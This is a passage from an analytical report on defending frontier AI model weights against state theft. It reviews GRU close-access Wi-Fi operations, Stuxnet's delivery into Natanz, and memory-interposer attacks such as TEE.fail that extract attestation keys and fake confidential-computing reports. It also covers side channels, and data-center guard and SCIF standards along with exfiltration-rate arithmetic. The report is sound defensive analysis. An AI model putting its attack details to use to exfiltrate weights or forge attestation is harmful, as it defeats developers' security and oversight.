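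Der Spiegel also reported that the Berlin unit had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The White House replied that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so in future, but did not say whether it had done so in the past. German prosecutors dropped their investigation in 2015 because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court.

The service has about 80 locations, so it can hardly be a last resort. Once an agency has a post inside an embassy, it can routinely listen to the phones and wireless networks around it, because doing so costs little extra. But a post can only pick up signals from nearby. The 2010 slide showed no post in The Hague, and when Russian military intelligence, the GRU, wanted to get into a wireless network there, it flew in a team.

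### The car outside the chemical weapons watchdog

On April 10, 2018, four GRU officers landed in Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. A Russian embassy official escorted them through customs. Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov were hackers. Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin were there to support them. The four checked into a hotel in The Hague next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW was looking into the use of chemical weapons in Syria and the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer.

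The US indictment, *United States of America v Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania), gives the fullest account of what they did. On April 11 Sotnikov and Minin rented a car, and the team hid equipment in the trunk for intercepting Wi-Fi signals from a distance and collecting users' login details. On April 13 they parked beside the OPCW's property with the trunk facing the building and a jacket over the antenna. They could control the equipment from a laptop or over a mobile phone connection.

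The equipment was already running when Dutch military intelligence stepped in, according to the Dutch government's statement in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW*. The Dutch civilian intelligence service and Britain helped. The Dutch escorted the four men out of the country instead of prosecuting them, as is usual with spies who have diplomatic cover. Russia later said the men had been on a routine trip to test the cybersecurity of its diplomatic missions.

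The team left its equipment behind, and one laptop contained a list of the Wi-Fi networks it had used. That list and other evidence let investigators link the hackers to four earlier trips.

| Trip | Target | What the team is known to have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro, July 2016 | Anti-doping officials at the Olympics | Unknown |
| Rio de Janeiro, August 2016 | The same | An official's login to a database of athletes' medical records |
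| Lausanne, September 2016 | A Canadian official at an anti-doping conference | The official's laptop, and through it a network in Canada |
| Kuala Lumpur, December 2017 | The investigation into the downing of Flight MH17, according to the Dutch | Unknown |
| The Hague, April 2018 | The OPCW | Nothing, as far as anyone has disclosed |

They had also bought train tickets to Switzerland for April 17. Serebriakov had searched online for the Spiez laboratory, which was analyzing the chemical from the Skripal poisoning.

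The Lausanne operation shows what a short visit can achieve. Morenets and Serebriakov arrived on September 18, 2016, and the next day they broke into the Wi-Fi of the hotel where the Canadian official was staying. From September 20, hackers used the official's credentials to get into the network of Canada's anti-doping agency, about 6,000 kilometers away. They stayed there until at least October 24, when the agency took its network offline. On the first day, the official had noticed that their "sent" folder contained a misspelled message they had not written.

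No team in these cases is known to have carried the stolen data home. The teams obtained access and passed it to colleagues in Russia, who took the data over the internet. This method would fail against air-gapped model weights unless the team also left behind a way to get terabytes out.

### Travel as the second choice

According to the indictment, the GRU usually hacked from Russia and sent these teams if remote hacking failed to capture login details, or if the accounts it had broken into lacked access to the information it wanted.

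Most of the cases fit this pattern. In early August 2016 the hackers sent deceptive emails to staff at the World Anti-Doping Agency and obtained the logins of about four people. These were apparently not enough, because Morenets and Serebriakov flew to Rio on August 13. Before they left on August 19, the hackers captured the password of an Olympic official who had logged in to the medical database from Brazil. In contrast, the hackers used malware to get into the world athletics federation's network and a computer at FIFA, the football federation, and the indictment mentions no trip to either.

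The first visit to Rio fits less well. Morenets was there from July 10 to 19, but the earliest date the indictment gives for hacking the anti-doping agency is July 18. The GRU may have tried earlier without leaving evidence. Or it may have sent someone in advance because it knew that the officials it cared about would soon be staying in a few hotels. An agency might therefore send people before it has exhausted remote methods if its targets will be in one place only briefly.

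The charges have also not been tested in court, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence* notes that they are only accusations. Still, American prosecutors had the GRU's own equipment to work from and little reason to invent a motive for the travel.

The Atlantic Council's *GRU 26165* (2022), an analysis of the hackers' unit, offers another explanation. Most of the known trips targeted investigations that embarrassed the Kremlin, so senior officials may have demanded quick results, whatever the risk. Officials could apply the same pressure to obtain frontier model weights.

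### Natanz

The best-known attack on a guarded, isolated site was against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuge halls are underground, and its control systems had no internet connection. But malware called Stuxnet reached the control systems and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and early 2010. Journalists and most specialists attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

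How Stuxnet got into Natanz is less certain. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. The engineer got into Natanz through a front company, collected information about its systems and, in 2007, helped deliver the malware on a USB drive. Their sources did not know whether the engineer plugged in the drive or infected a colleague's equipment.

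In January 2024 Modderkolk published a different version in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. It identified the recruit as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai who died in a motorcycle accident in January 2009, and suggested that the malware had arrived in a water pump. Ralph Langner, who did much of the early analysis of Stuxnet, objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of the malware. In both versions Dutch intelligence used an engineer with access to the plant, but the versions differ on who the engineer was and what the engineer carried, and both rest mainly on anonymous sources.

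The technical evidence about the later versions is better. The security company Symantec found that they had spread from five organizations in Iran, which the attackers infected between June 2009 and May 2010. These were reportedly contractors whose staff could carry the malware into the plant without knowing it. If both accounts are right, the attackers used a recruited person first and unwitting people later, and did not need to defeat the guards in either case.

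Natanz is strong evidence that a state can get code into an isolated site, but weaker evidence that it can steal data from one, because sabotage doesn't require sending much back. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, and a 2-terabyte weights file is about 4 million times larger. The engineer reportedly brought out information about how the plant was set up, but that would also have been a small amount of data.

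### Getting close without traveling

Since the operation in The Hague, Russian hackers have found ways to exploit local networks remotely. The clearest example is an intrusion targeting an organization in Washington, D.C., that worked on Ukraine. The security company Volexity discovered it in early 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, and described it publicly in 2024.

SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* reports that the hackers had guessed some of the target's passwords, but its internet services also required a second proof of identity, which they lacked. The target's Wi-Fi required only a username and password. So they hacked another organization across the street and joined the Wi-Fi from a computer there that had both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They had also compromised a third organization nearby. TechTarget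 adds that they later got back in through a Wi-Fi network that the target had not completely isolated.

Volexity and Microsoft linked the hackers to the group that Western governments identify as GRU Unit 26165, the unit of Morenets and Serebriakov. Volexity said the method "effectively amounts to a close access operation" without the risk of arrest. The target had made its internet services harder to attack, so the hackers turned to its local signals, as the GRU's traveling teams had, but did so remotely.

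Remote proximity attacks have not necessarily replaced visits. In its post *The Evolution of Russian Physical-Cyber Espionage*, Trellix, a company that sells security products, found no evidence of a Russian group using the technique again. Trellix suggests that it takes too much planning for routine use, because the hackers need a suitable computer in the right building. An isolated data center may have no such building nearby.

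Attacks on hotel Wi-Fi have changed more. In 2016 the GRU sent two officers to Lausanne to compromise one hotel's network. Microsoft (2026) reports that since May 2026, hackers linked to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, have manipulated traffic on hotel and similar networks in several countries to steal guests' logins and infect their computers. The hackers used AI for much of this work. The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* lists victims in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia.

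Microsoft does not yet know how the hackers got into the networks. But many of the affected venues use similar equipment and management systems, which suggests that the hackers broke into shared services instead of visiting each hotel. An earlier campaign also worked at scale, reaching more places than any agency could send officers to. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in April that hackers linked to the GRU had used known flaws in old internet routers to collect login tokens (data that keeps someone signed in) from users on more than 18,000 networks.

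### Teenagers instead of officers

Agencies can also pay other people to get close. In September 2025 Dutch police arrested two 17-year-olds on suspicion of spying. One boy's father told the newspaper De Telegraaf that pro-Russian hackers had recruited them over Telegram. He said they were accused of carrying a device that detects Wi-Fi networks past the headquarters of Europol and Eurojust and several embassies in The Hague, according to The Record.

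Infosecurity Magazine's *Teen Tied to Russian Hackers in Dutch Cyber Espionage Probe* reports the prosecutors' own account from that October. They suspect one teenager of being in contact with a hacker group affiliated with the Russian government, telling two others to map Wi-Fi networks on several occasions, and selling the results. Police questioned the third suspect, also 17, but did not arrest them because their role was limited. No verdict appears to have been reported, so these remain allegations.

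A British case did end in convictions. In May 2025 a London court sentenced Orlin Roussev, a Bulgarian who ran a spy ring for Russia from an English seaside town, to ten years and eight months in prison. The ring had planned to intercept phone signals near a US military base in Stuttgart, where it believed Ukrainian soldiers were training, but police arrested its members first.

If the Dutch allegations are true, this sort of close access takes few people and little money. The team in The Hague had four officers and about $45,000 in cash, while the teenagers only had to carry a small device through the city. An agency also risks little embarrassment if hired helpers go to prison. But walking past a building only shows which networks are there. Breaking into a network or getting a device inside is harder and still takes skilled people or a recruited employee.

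### How far can anyone trust this pattern?

The cases suggest that sending skilled officers is a costly fallback that becomes more useful as networks get harder to attack, as in the worked example. But successful operations that stay secret might look quite different.

The risk of capture per trip is probably lower than the 20% implied by the OPCW case, in which the Dutch caught the team on one of five known trips. Nobody had publicly described the earlier trips before the capture, and investigators could examine the team's laptop only because they had caught the team. Teams that have never been caught are missing from the figures.

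Secrecy also hides successful hacking, but probably not to the same extent. Remote intruders leave traces on their victims' computers, and companies such as Microsoft and Volexity publish what they find. Visits are mostly investigated by counterintelligence services, which, as the Dutch government acknowledged, rarely publish their findings. The public record therefore probably understates how often states use close access. It is better evidence of why they use it, because there is no obvious reason secrecy would hide visits made before any hacking attempt and reveal only those made after hacking failed. But nearly all the evidence on motive concerns one Russian unit. The Atlantic Council found no public record of similar trips by the SVR, and China's practice may differ from both.

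### Does the risk of arrest keep states away?

Exposure hurt the GRU because one failed operation revealed years of others. Small Wars Journal's *Operational Exposure in the Age of Attribution* (2026) reports that two of the team's passports had consecutive numbers, the phones had first connected near the GRU's barracks in Moscow, and a taxi receipt showed a ride from the barracks to the airport. The Dutch government said it went public to make it harder for the officers to work abroad.

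The officers faced fewer consequences. None has stood trial, and Trellix notes that the GRU later put Serebriakov in charge of Unit 74455, its best-known group of destructive hackers. The GRU also kept targeting the OPCW, sending it deceptive emails about a month after the expulsions, according to reporting by the Dutch newspaper NRC that the blog post summarizes. Getting caught seems to have pushed the GRU back to remote methods, at least for a while.

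A spy would probably face more risk in the United States, where the FBI watches foreign diplomats closely and could charge anyone without immunity. The GRU's decision to reach its Washington target through a neighbor's computer is consistent with that, but the cost and effort of sending someone would also explain it.

But states have accepted the risk before. In December 1999 the FBI arrested Stanislav Gusev, a Russian diplomat, outside the State Department, where he was picking up transmissions from a bug in the molding of a seventh-floor conference room. The United States expelled Gusev, who had immunity, and officials never publicly explained who had put the bug inside one of the most closely guarded buildings in Washington. An expulsion would probably not deter a state that would spend up to $1 billion on a set of weights.

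### Offices and data halls

Most of the targets in these cases were hotels and offices, where people used Wi-Fi and carried laptops in and out. By contrast, the servers in a data hall normally communicate over cables, few people work there, and a large campus can keep strangers' cars well away from the building. The equipment in the GRU's rental car would have had little to intercept if the OPCW had used no Wi-Fi.

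The cases therefore apply more directly to AI developers' offices than to their data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, where neighbors are close and China has a consulate. If an engineer there can log in to a system that reads the weights, a state can target the engineer's laptop, at the office or in a hotel, instead of the data center. Keeping the weights off any system that staff can reach from the office would help against this, but fortifying the data center would not.

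Once a developer has done that and banned wireless devices around the machines that hold the weights, a team in a parked car would probably gain very little. The state would need to get someone inside, which states can sometimes do at guarded sites, as Natanz and the State Department bug show. A recruit with a job to do there, as the Natanz engineer reportedly had, would attract less notice than a stranger.

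## How far does physical access defeat encryption and secure chips?

A thief who steals an encrypted drive cannot read the weights without the key. But in practice accelerators can only run a model on decrypted weights. RAND therefore warns that encryption alone fails if an attacker with physical access can leave behind something that acts when a legitimate user unlocks the data. An intruder who fits a small device to a server on Monday could get the weights on Thursday, when an engineer loads the model.

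The argument that physical access undermines every other control is hard to fault for an ordinary server, because anyone who opens the case can reach the memory modules that hold both the decrypted data and the key. Chipmakers have responded by shrinking the part of the machine where data is readable. Whether the argument still holds depends on how well they have succeeded, what the intruder can touch, and for how long.

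### Where the weights are readable

In confidential computing, a processor sets aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment and encrypts whatever that area writes to memory, using a key that never leaves the processor. Intel's main version for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) from the software that manages the server, so a hacker with full administrator rights should see only encrypted data.

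NVIDIA extended this to AI accelerators with its Hopper chips and kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. Because NVIDIA publishes few details, Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed how the Hopper version works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The Hopper version depends on TDX or SEV in the neighboring processor. The weights enter that processor's protected virtual machine, then cross an encrypted link to the accelerator, which decrypts them.

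| Where the weights are | Protection in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Storage drive | Encrypted with the developer's key |
| Processor's memory modules | Encrypted by the processor |
| Link from processor to accelerator | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Unencrypted on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell and Rubin |
| Accelerator's own memory | Readable, but sealed inside the chip package |
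| Accelerator's computing cores | Readable, but sealed inside the chip package |

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the accelerator's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe them as encrypted there. Gu and colleagues say that code and data must be unencrypted in that memory while the accelerator works. Gu and colleagues are probably right, because they investigated the security design, while Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security as given. NVIDIA's release notes also mention encrypting the traffic to memory on one card whose memory chips are outside the package, which suggests that NVIDIA treats memory inside the package differently.

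The protection no longer has to slow models much. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-accelerator server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost 1% to 3% of their speed when answering users and 10% to 13% when training. Badly configured software lost 30% to 40%. The training slowdown came entirely from encrypting traffic between accelerators.

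### How a developer checks a distant machine

Before sending the key that decrypts the weights, a developer needs to verify that the receiving machine is protected, a check called attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret, and the chip uses a key derived from that secret to sign a report of what hardware and software is running. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. NVIDIA describes a setup in which a separate service releases the decryption key only after the report passes.

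Attestation would let a developer run its model in a building that somebody else owns. It also makes signing keys very valuable, because anyone who extracts one can sign a false report from an unprotected machine.

Manufacturers do not promise to stop a determined intruder. An older NVIDIA post did state that the technology blocks "anyone with physical access to the servers", but the company's white paper claims less. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) promises protection against "basic physical attacks", such as a device that taps the processor's memory or its link to the accelerator, and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". But NVIDIA relies on Intel or AMD to protect the processor's memory, and neither company promises to stop a device that taps it. In 2025, researchers showed that this gap matters.

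### Tapping the memory for under $1,000

All the main attacks of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The processor has already encrypted the data that passes through it. But current server processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one memory address. An eavesdropper sees two scrambled values. Once they work out which is which, they can read every later answer without learning the encryption key. This attack works well when a program handles a secret in small pieces with few possible values, which is how much encryption software handles its keys.

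| Attack | Tested on | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | False attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; other signing keys on AMD |

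SGX is an Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

Such equipment used to cost far more. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes a setup for observing which memory addresses a protected program used. Later researchers priced that setup at about $170,000. The BadRAM attack cut the cost to almost nothing by altering a memory module so that two addresses led to the same location. De Meulemeester reports in *BadRAM* that the attack required one-time access to the module, and that Intel and AMD now check for such duplicate addresses.

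Battering RAM got around that check. KU Leuven, the researchers' university, says the attack needs only limited physical access to a server's motherboard. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device used in the attack behaves normally at first and starts redirecting memory traffic when someone flips a switch. An inspection that tests the machine only at startup would therefore miss it.

WireTap only reads memory traffic, without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how researchers built the device from second-hand electronics and extracted the key that SGX machines use to identify themselves. Both attacks worked on the older memory, which today's AI servers mostly no longer use.

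In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that the newer DDR5 memory can be tapped too, using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated signal recorder. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports. They could then pass off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and they ran AI workloads with no protection while every check succeeded.

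Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes, but that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. A burglar with an interposer and no control over the server's software would fail. Compromising the kernel is easy for someone who owns the machine but much harder for an intruder in a developer's own data hall, who would need help from a hacker or an insider.

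Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix for existing chips. Intel (2025) says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change how its processors encrypt memory. In *TEE Anchor*, written almost a year after the disclosures, Sakurai (2026) still considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic.

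Attestation can fail even if no intruder enters the hall. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but the result weakens the idea that the chips are safe as long as nobody touches them.

### What this means for memory inside the chip package

Manufacturers stack an accelerator's main memory beside the computing chip in one sealed package, so there is no slot where an attacker could insert an interposer. To tap the connections, an attacker would have to cut the package open, which Gu and colleagues call technically challenging, with a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. De Meulemeester lists tightly integrated memory and stronger encryption as the two sound defenses against memory attacks.

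The 2025 attacks therefore show that the processor next to a modern accelerator is a weak point, not that anyone can read the weights out of the accelerator itself. The weights pass through that processor's protected virtual machine before reaching the accelerator, and Gu and colleagues conclude that whoever compromises the virtual machine has effectively defeated the accelerator's protection as well.

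Physical access helps an intruder more with stealing a key than with stealing the weights themselves. The TEE.fail equipment could monitor only one of the 16 or more memory channels in a server, so Chuang and colleagues arranged for the secret they wanted to pass through that channel. That is practical for a 256-bit key. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 11 Blackwell accelerators with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, and therefore two eight-accelerator servers. Recording everything that passed through their processors' memory would take at least 16 tapped modules, and most of the recording would still be encrypted. The yes-or-no trick does little for weights, because each encrypted block contains several numbers that could take an enormous range of values.

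However, a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. No one appears to have done this with a model anywhere near frontier size, but it would be rash to assume that such attacks could only give a state keys, and never the weights themselves.

Model weights are much less protected without confidential computing. *CloakLM* (2026) describes Hermes, earlier work that accurately reconstructed models' designs and weights by recording the traffic between processor and accelerator. It also describes TunnelS, an attack that copied the contents of an accelerator's memory without disturbing its work. Sealing memory inside the package does not help if its contents can be read out through an ordinary connection. In confidential mode, NVIDIA encrypts the link, disables the debugging port and blocks the server's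 management controller from reaching customers' data, which should stop the simpler versions of both attacks.

A stolen key gives a state the weights only under certain conditions. With an attestation key, a state could get a developer's systems to send weights to a machine it controls, if those systems release weights to any machine with a valid report. A developer that runs its best model only on its own isolated servers would never send the weights to an outside machine. With the key that decrypts the weights, a state would still need the encrypted file, perhaps from a backup. The memory attacks are therefore a more serious problem for a developer that rents computing from many suppliers than for one that owns and guards its machines.

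### Signals that leak through the air

Chips draw more power for some operations than others, and they give off faint radio signals and sometimes sound. With enough recordings of these side channels, an analyst can sometimes work out what a chip was computing without touching the memory.

In the most impressive public results, researchers extracted encryption keys. In work first published in 2013, Daniel Genkin, who later helped develop TEE.fail, and two colleagues used a microphone several meters away to extract a key from the sound of a laptop's electronics. In 2016, Genkin and colleagues extracted a key from the radio signals given off by a laptop in the next room. Both attacks relied on particular encryption software that the researchers could prompt to use the same key repeatedly. The software's developers then changed it.

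Researchers have also recovered model weights through side channels, but under much easier conditions. Péter Horváth and colleagues recovered them from small image-recognition networks on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, low-power computers for robots and cameras, by holding a probe very close to the chip. A frontier model has many thousands of times more weights, spread over several accelerators that handle many users' requests at once.

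As with implants, a key is far easier to leak than a whole model. If a side channel revealed 1,000 bits per second, an outside listener would need roughly 500 years to collect 2 terabytes. The listener can only collect what the hardware gives off, and can't compress the weights first as a thief who controls the server could.

Signals from any one machine are also hard to pick out in a working data hall, because thousands of similar machines run at the same time and fans, pumps and power supplies add noise. No public experiment appears to have recovered a key or a frontier model's weights from outside such a hall, so the public evidence does not support the fear that a van across the road could collect a whole model. Intelligence agencies may have better methods that they keep secret, so shielding the few machines that handle keys could still be sensible.

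Hackers can also exploit some side channels without physical access, so physical barriers would not help. Software on the same accelerator can extract some information from precise timings or from the counters that programmers use to measure performance. NVIDIA restricts the timers and switches off the counters in confidential mode.

### Making the hardware resist

The simplest remedy for the memory attacks is to vary the encryption so that identical data looks different each time. NVIDIA already does this on the link between processor and accelerator by changing one encryption input with every message. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers also did it for memory, but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up this stronger method to protect up to a terabyte. De Meulemeester says that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned strong memory encryption, so better protection would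 probably reduce speed or capacity.

Another remedy is to check who has the chip, since a chip cannot protect itself from an attacker who physically holds it. Under Sakurai's proposal, the owner of a data center registers the unique number of each processor and signs a certificate for it. A developer then refuses to release weights to any processor that is not on the owner's list, even if its attestation is otherwise valid. In a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors.

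Ownership checks would stop a state that set up a fake machine in its own laboratory, but not an intruder in the real data center. Sakurai explicitly excludes that intruder because the owner is responsible for physical security. The scheme therefore restores the chip's guarantee by making it depend on guards, which is close to the opposite of what confidential computing was meant to do.

Banks and governments have long kept encryption keys in tamper-responsive enclosures, sealed modules that erase the keys when someone opens or drills into the case. Thiergart and colleagues require the devices that encrypt traffic between sites to meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such modules. At that level, opening the cover must trigger erasure. Level 4, the strictest, requires protection on every side.

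Accelerators are much harder to enclose than a module that guards keys. A single Blackwell chip can use about 1,000 watts, so an enclosure would need openings for coolant and power, and technicians would have to open it whenever a part failed. False alarms would interrupt training runs. A dedicated module for weights is still a proposal, which Gekker and colleagues describe as something to "design and build". RAND's experts gave a state-level attacker roughly even odds of getting past tamper protection, so even good enclosures would not be impenetrable.

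Automatically erased keys are already common and work well against outright theft. NVIDIA's accelerators create temporary keys for each session and destroy them when the machine resets. Encrypting the processor's memory also blocks an older attack. In 2008 a team led by Princeton researchers showed that memory chips keep their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power, and longer if chilled. A thief who tried this on a server with encrypted memory would recover only scrambled data.

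A developer can also design the whole facility so that no single chip has to be perfect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites built to SL5 for running trained models. The design divides the system into parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. A compromised part that can only receive data over a line cannot send the weights back along it. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that a circuit or program meets its specification.

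RAND says that developers could build such sites now with proven technology. The sites would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general commercial use. The design also restricts physical access, so even a facility planned from the circuits up with state attackers in mind does not rely on its hardware to withstand people who can reach it.

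### A minute, several visits, or a stolen server

How far physical access defeats encryption and secure chips depends mostly on how long and how often the attacker has access, and on whether someone who controls the software helps. The judgments below assume that the developer encrypts its stored weights, uses current confidential computing and has no unusual weaknesses.

| Access | What it could defeat | What should still hold |
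|---|---|---|
| Listening from outside | Possibly a poorly protected key | Whole weights |
| A minute in the hall, with servers closed | An unlocked port, or a rule that the network is isolated | Encryption of drives, memory and links |
| Several minutes inside one server | With control of its software, the processor's memory protection and attestation | The accelerator's sealed memory, unless the processor gives access to it |
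| Repeated visits | Limits on outgoing data, and protection of many servers | Tamper-responsive modules, for a while |
| Taking a server away | Over time, the server's attestation key | Weights in memory, which vanish with the power |

Someone with a minute of physical access can pull out an encrypted drive or, more dangerously, plug in a device for hackers to use. Locked racks and disabled ports would stop most such attempts.

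Someone has to shut a server down and open it to fit an interposer, because the memory in ordinary servers can't be changed while they are running. A developer could treat every unexplained shutdown as a possible intrusion and inspect the machine before returning it to service. But on a large campus with dozens of hardware faults a day, one more failed server would not attract much attention, a technician with a work order has a good reason to open it, and an escort might not recognize an interposer.

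Repeated visits are far more useful to a spy than a single visit. The spy can correct mistakes, move to other servers, and get around a cap on outgoing data by planting a recording device and collecting it later. In the public attacks, researchers had their machines to themselves and could fail as often as they liked. A spy in a working data hall would have to get the same result under time pressure, on a configuration they might not have been able to practice on.

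Removing a whole server has limited value to an attacker. The weights disappear from its memory when the power goes off, though a laboratory could still take its time extracting the attestation key that identifies the server. But the developer would presumably notice that the server was missing and could then remove its processor from the list of trusted machines. Sakurai's scheme lets the owner do this without waiting for Intel or AMD.

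The claim that physical access undermines every other control is therefore too strong. An intruder with only a few minutes and no accomplice would still face working encryption. The claim is much closer to true for an intruder who can come back and has help from a hacker or an administrator, which an intelligence agency would try to arrange.

### Could better chips replace guards?

Better chips would reduce what an intruder gains from getting in. In the earlier invented example of a planted device, the hackers' overall chance of success was 0.155. Suppose that better chips cut their chance with a device from 0.4 to 0.1:

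(0.3 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.065

To get the same result with guards and inspections alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of a planted device from 30% to about 4%. Better chips would also give some protection against bribed technicians.

Thiergart and colleagues list what accelerators would need at SL5. Each accelerator would control access to its own memory without relying on the host processor, run only approved code, and encrypt its traffic with other accelerators. The parts that hold unencrypted data would resist tampering. Today's products meet some of these requirements. Blackwell encrypts its links, but Thiergart and colleagues note that its memory isolation and code checks still depend on the host processor. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require the developer to trust the host processor, as evidence that an alternative is possible.

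They also identify a gap that is not physical. An attacker might combine several individually approved operations to leak the weights, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, goes further than Blackwell. It encrypts every connection among the 72 accelerators and 36 processors in one rack, according to VentureBeat, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also advertises a version that frontier developers can use without having to trust the building's owner. The rack uses NVIDIA's own Arm-based processors, so the attacks on Intel and AMD would not necessarily work on it. But encrypting the connections does not by itself rule out the weakness that TEE.fail exploited, because the memory traffic it tapped was also encrypted.

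Chips that manufacturers guarantee will withstand a skilled intruder are probably years away. Thiergart and colleagues, who hope to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, warn that new security features take years to develop and that AI developers have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Until manufacturers include physical attacks in their guarantees, developers will have to control who can open the servers that handle weights and keys.

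## Which physical measures prevent theft, and what does heavy spending add?

RAND and the SL5 task force both recommend ways for a developer to control who and what gets near its servers. Some of these measures hinder thieves, while others mainly protect the site from attack. A developer that wants to prevent theft of its weights should know which kind it is paying for.

### What RAND asks for at each level

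RAND already expects guards and restricted entry at SL2. The table shows the main measures it adds at higher levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines | Nobody can enter alone or in a pair without further approval | Several armed guards at all times |
| People inside | Frequent sweeps for intruders, such as hourly | Paper and digital records of every entry | Nobody works alone |
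| Foreign devices | Regular sweeps, such as monthly | No phones, laptops or drives in or near the room | Detailed inspections, such as weekly |
| Ports and wireless parts | Software blocks unapproved USB devices | Removed or sealed where feasible | Removed or physically disabled |
| Stray signals | No requirement | A separate room, out of sight of windows and away from thin shared walls | Protection equal to that for highly classified information |

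At SL3, RAND also expects testers to try to break in, and wants the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to manage the guards. That could be awkward for developers who rent their data centers.

An outsider at an SL3 site already has to get past two locked doors or checkpoints. Most of the measures RAND adds above SL3 restrict staff, technicians and the things they carry. The armed guards at SL5 are the main exception.

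RAND also caps the data leaving an SL5 site's isolated network at 50 gigabytes a month by any means, including drives and paper, and requires several people to approve each transfer. At that rate, a thief would need 40 months to remove a 2-terabyte model, but only 12 days if they could compress it 100-fold, so the approvals matter as much as the cap.

### Building a data center like a SCIF

Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their draft standard on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for building SCIFs. They divide a site into Red Zones, where machines can reach protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps where pipes, ducts and power lines pass through. The draft allows windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a vestibule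 with two interlocking doors, and sensors check that nobody has followed an authorized person in.

The draft also calls for radio shielding around each Red Zone and for dedicated power equipment, so that an eavesdropper can't measure the power line to work out what the machines are doing. Systems that process the most sensitive models go in shielded racks inside the shielded zone. Cables carrying traffic from a weight enclave out of a Red Zone run through hardened conduit with alarms. An ordinary SCIF needs such conduit only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues want it for encrypted traffic too.

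Offices where staff connect to the isolated network have to meet the same rules. A researcher connecting from San Francisco would have to work in a Red Zone, without a phone, a wireless headset or video calls. Researchers would like this part of the plan least. Known close-access operations have mostly targeted places where people work, so securing offices is probably a better use of money than a thicker wall around the servers.

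Under ICD 705, guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm where secret material is left out, and 15 minutes where staff have locked it in approved containers. Staff can't lock a running server in a container, so the five-minute rule would presumably apply to a data hall. Five minutes is quick enough to discover most break-ins but not always to stop them, since the thieves in the IAEA's example needed only three. If an intruder could copy the weights onto a drive at 400 megabytes per second, the drive would hold 120 gigabytes after five minutes, or 6% of a 2-terabyte model. An intruder who could fill 20 drives at once at that rate would have the whole model in just over four minutes.

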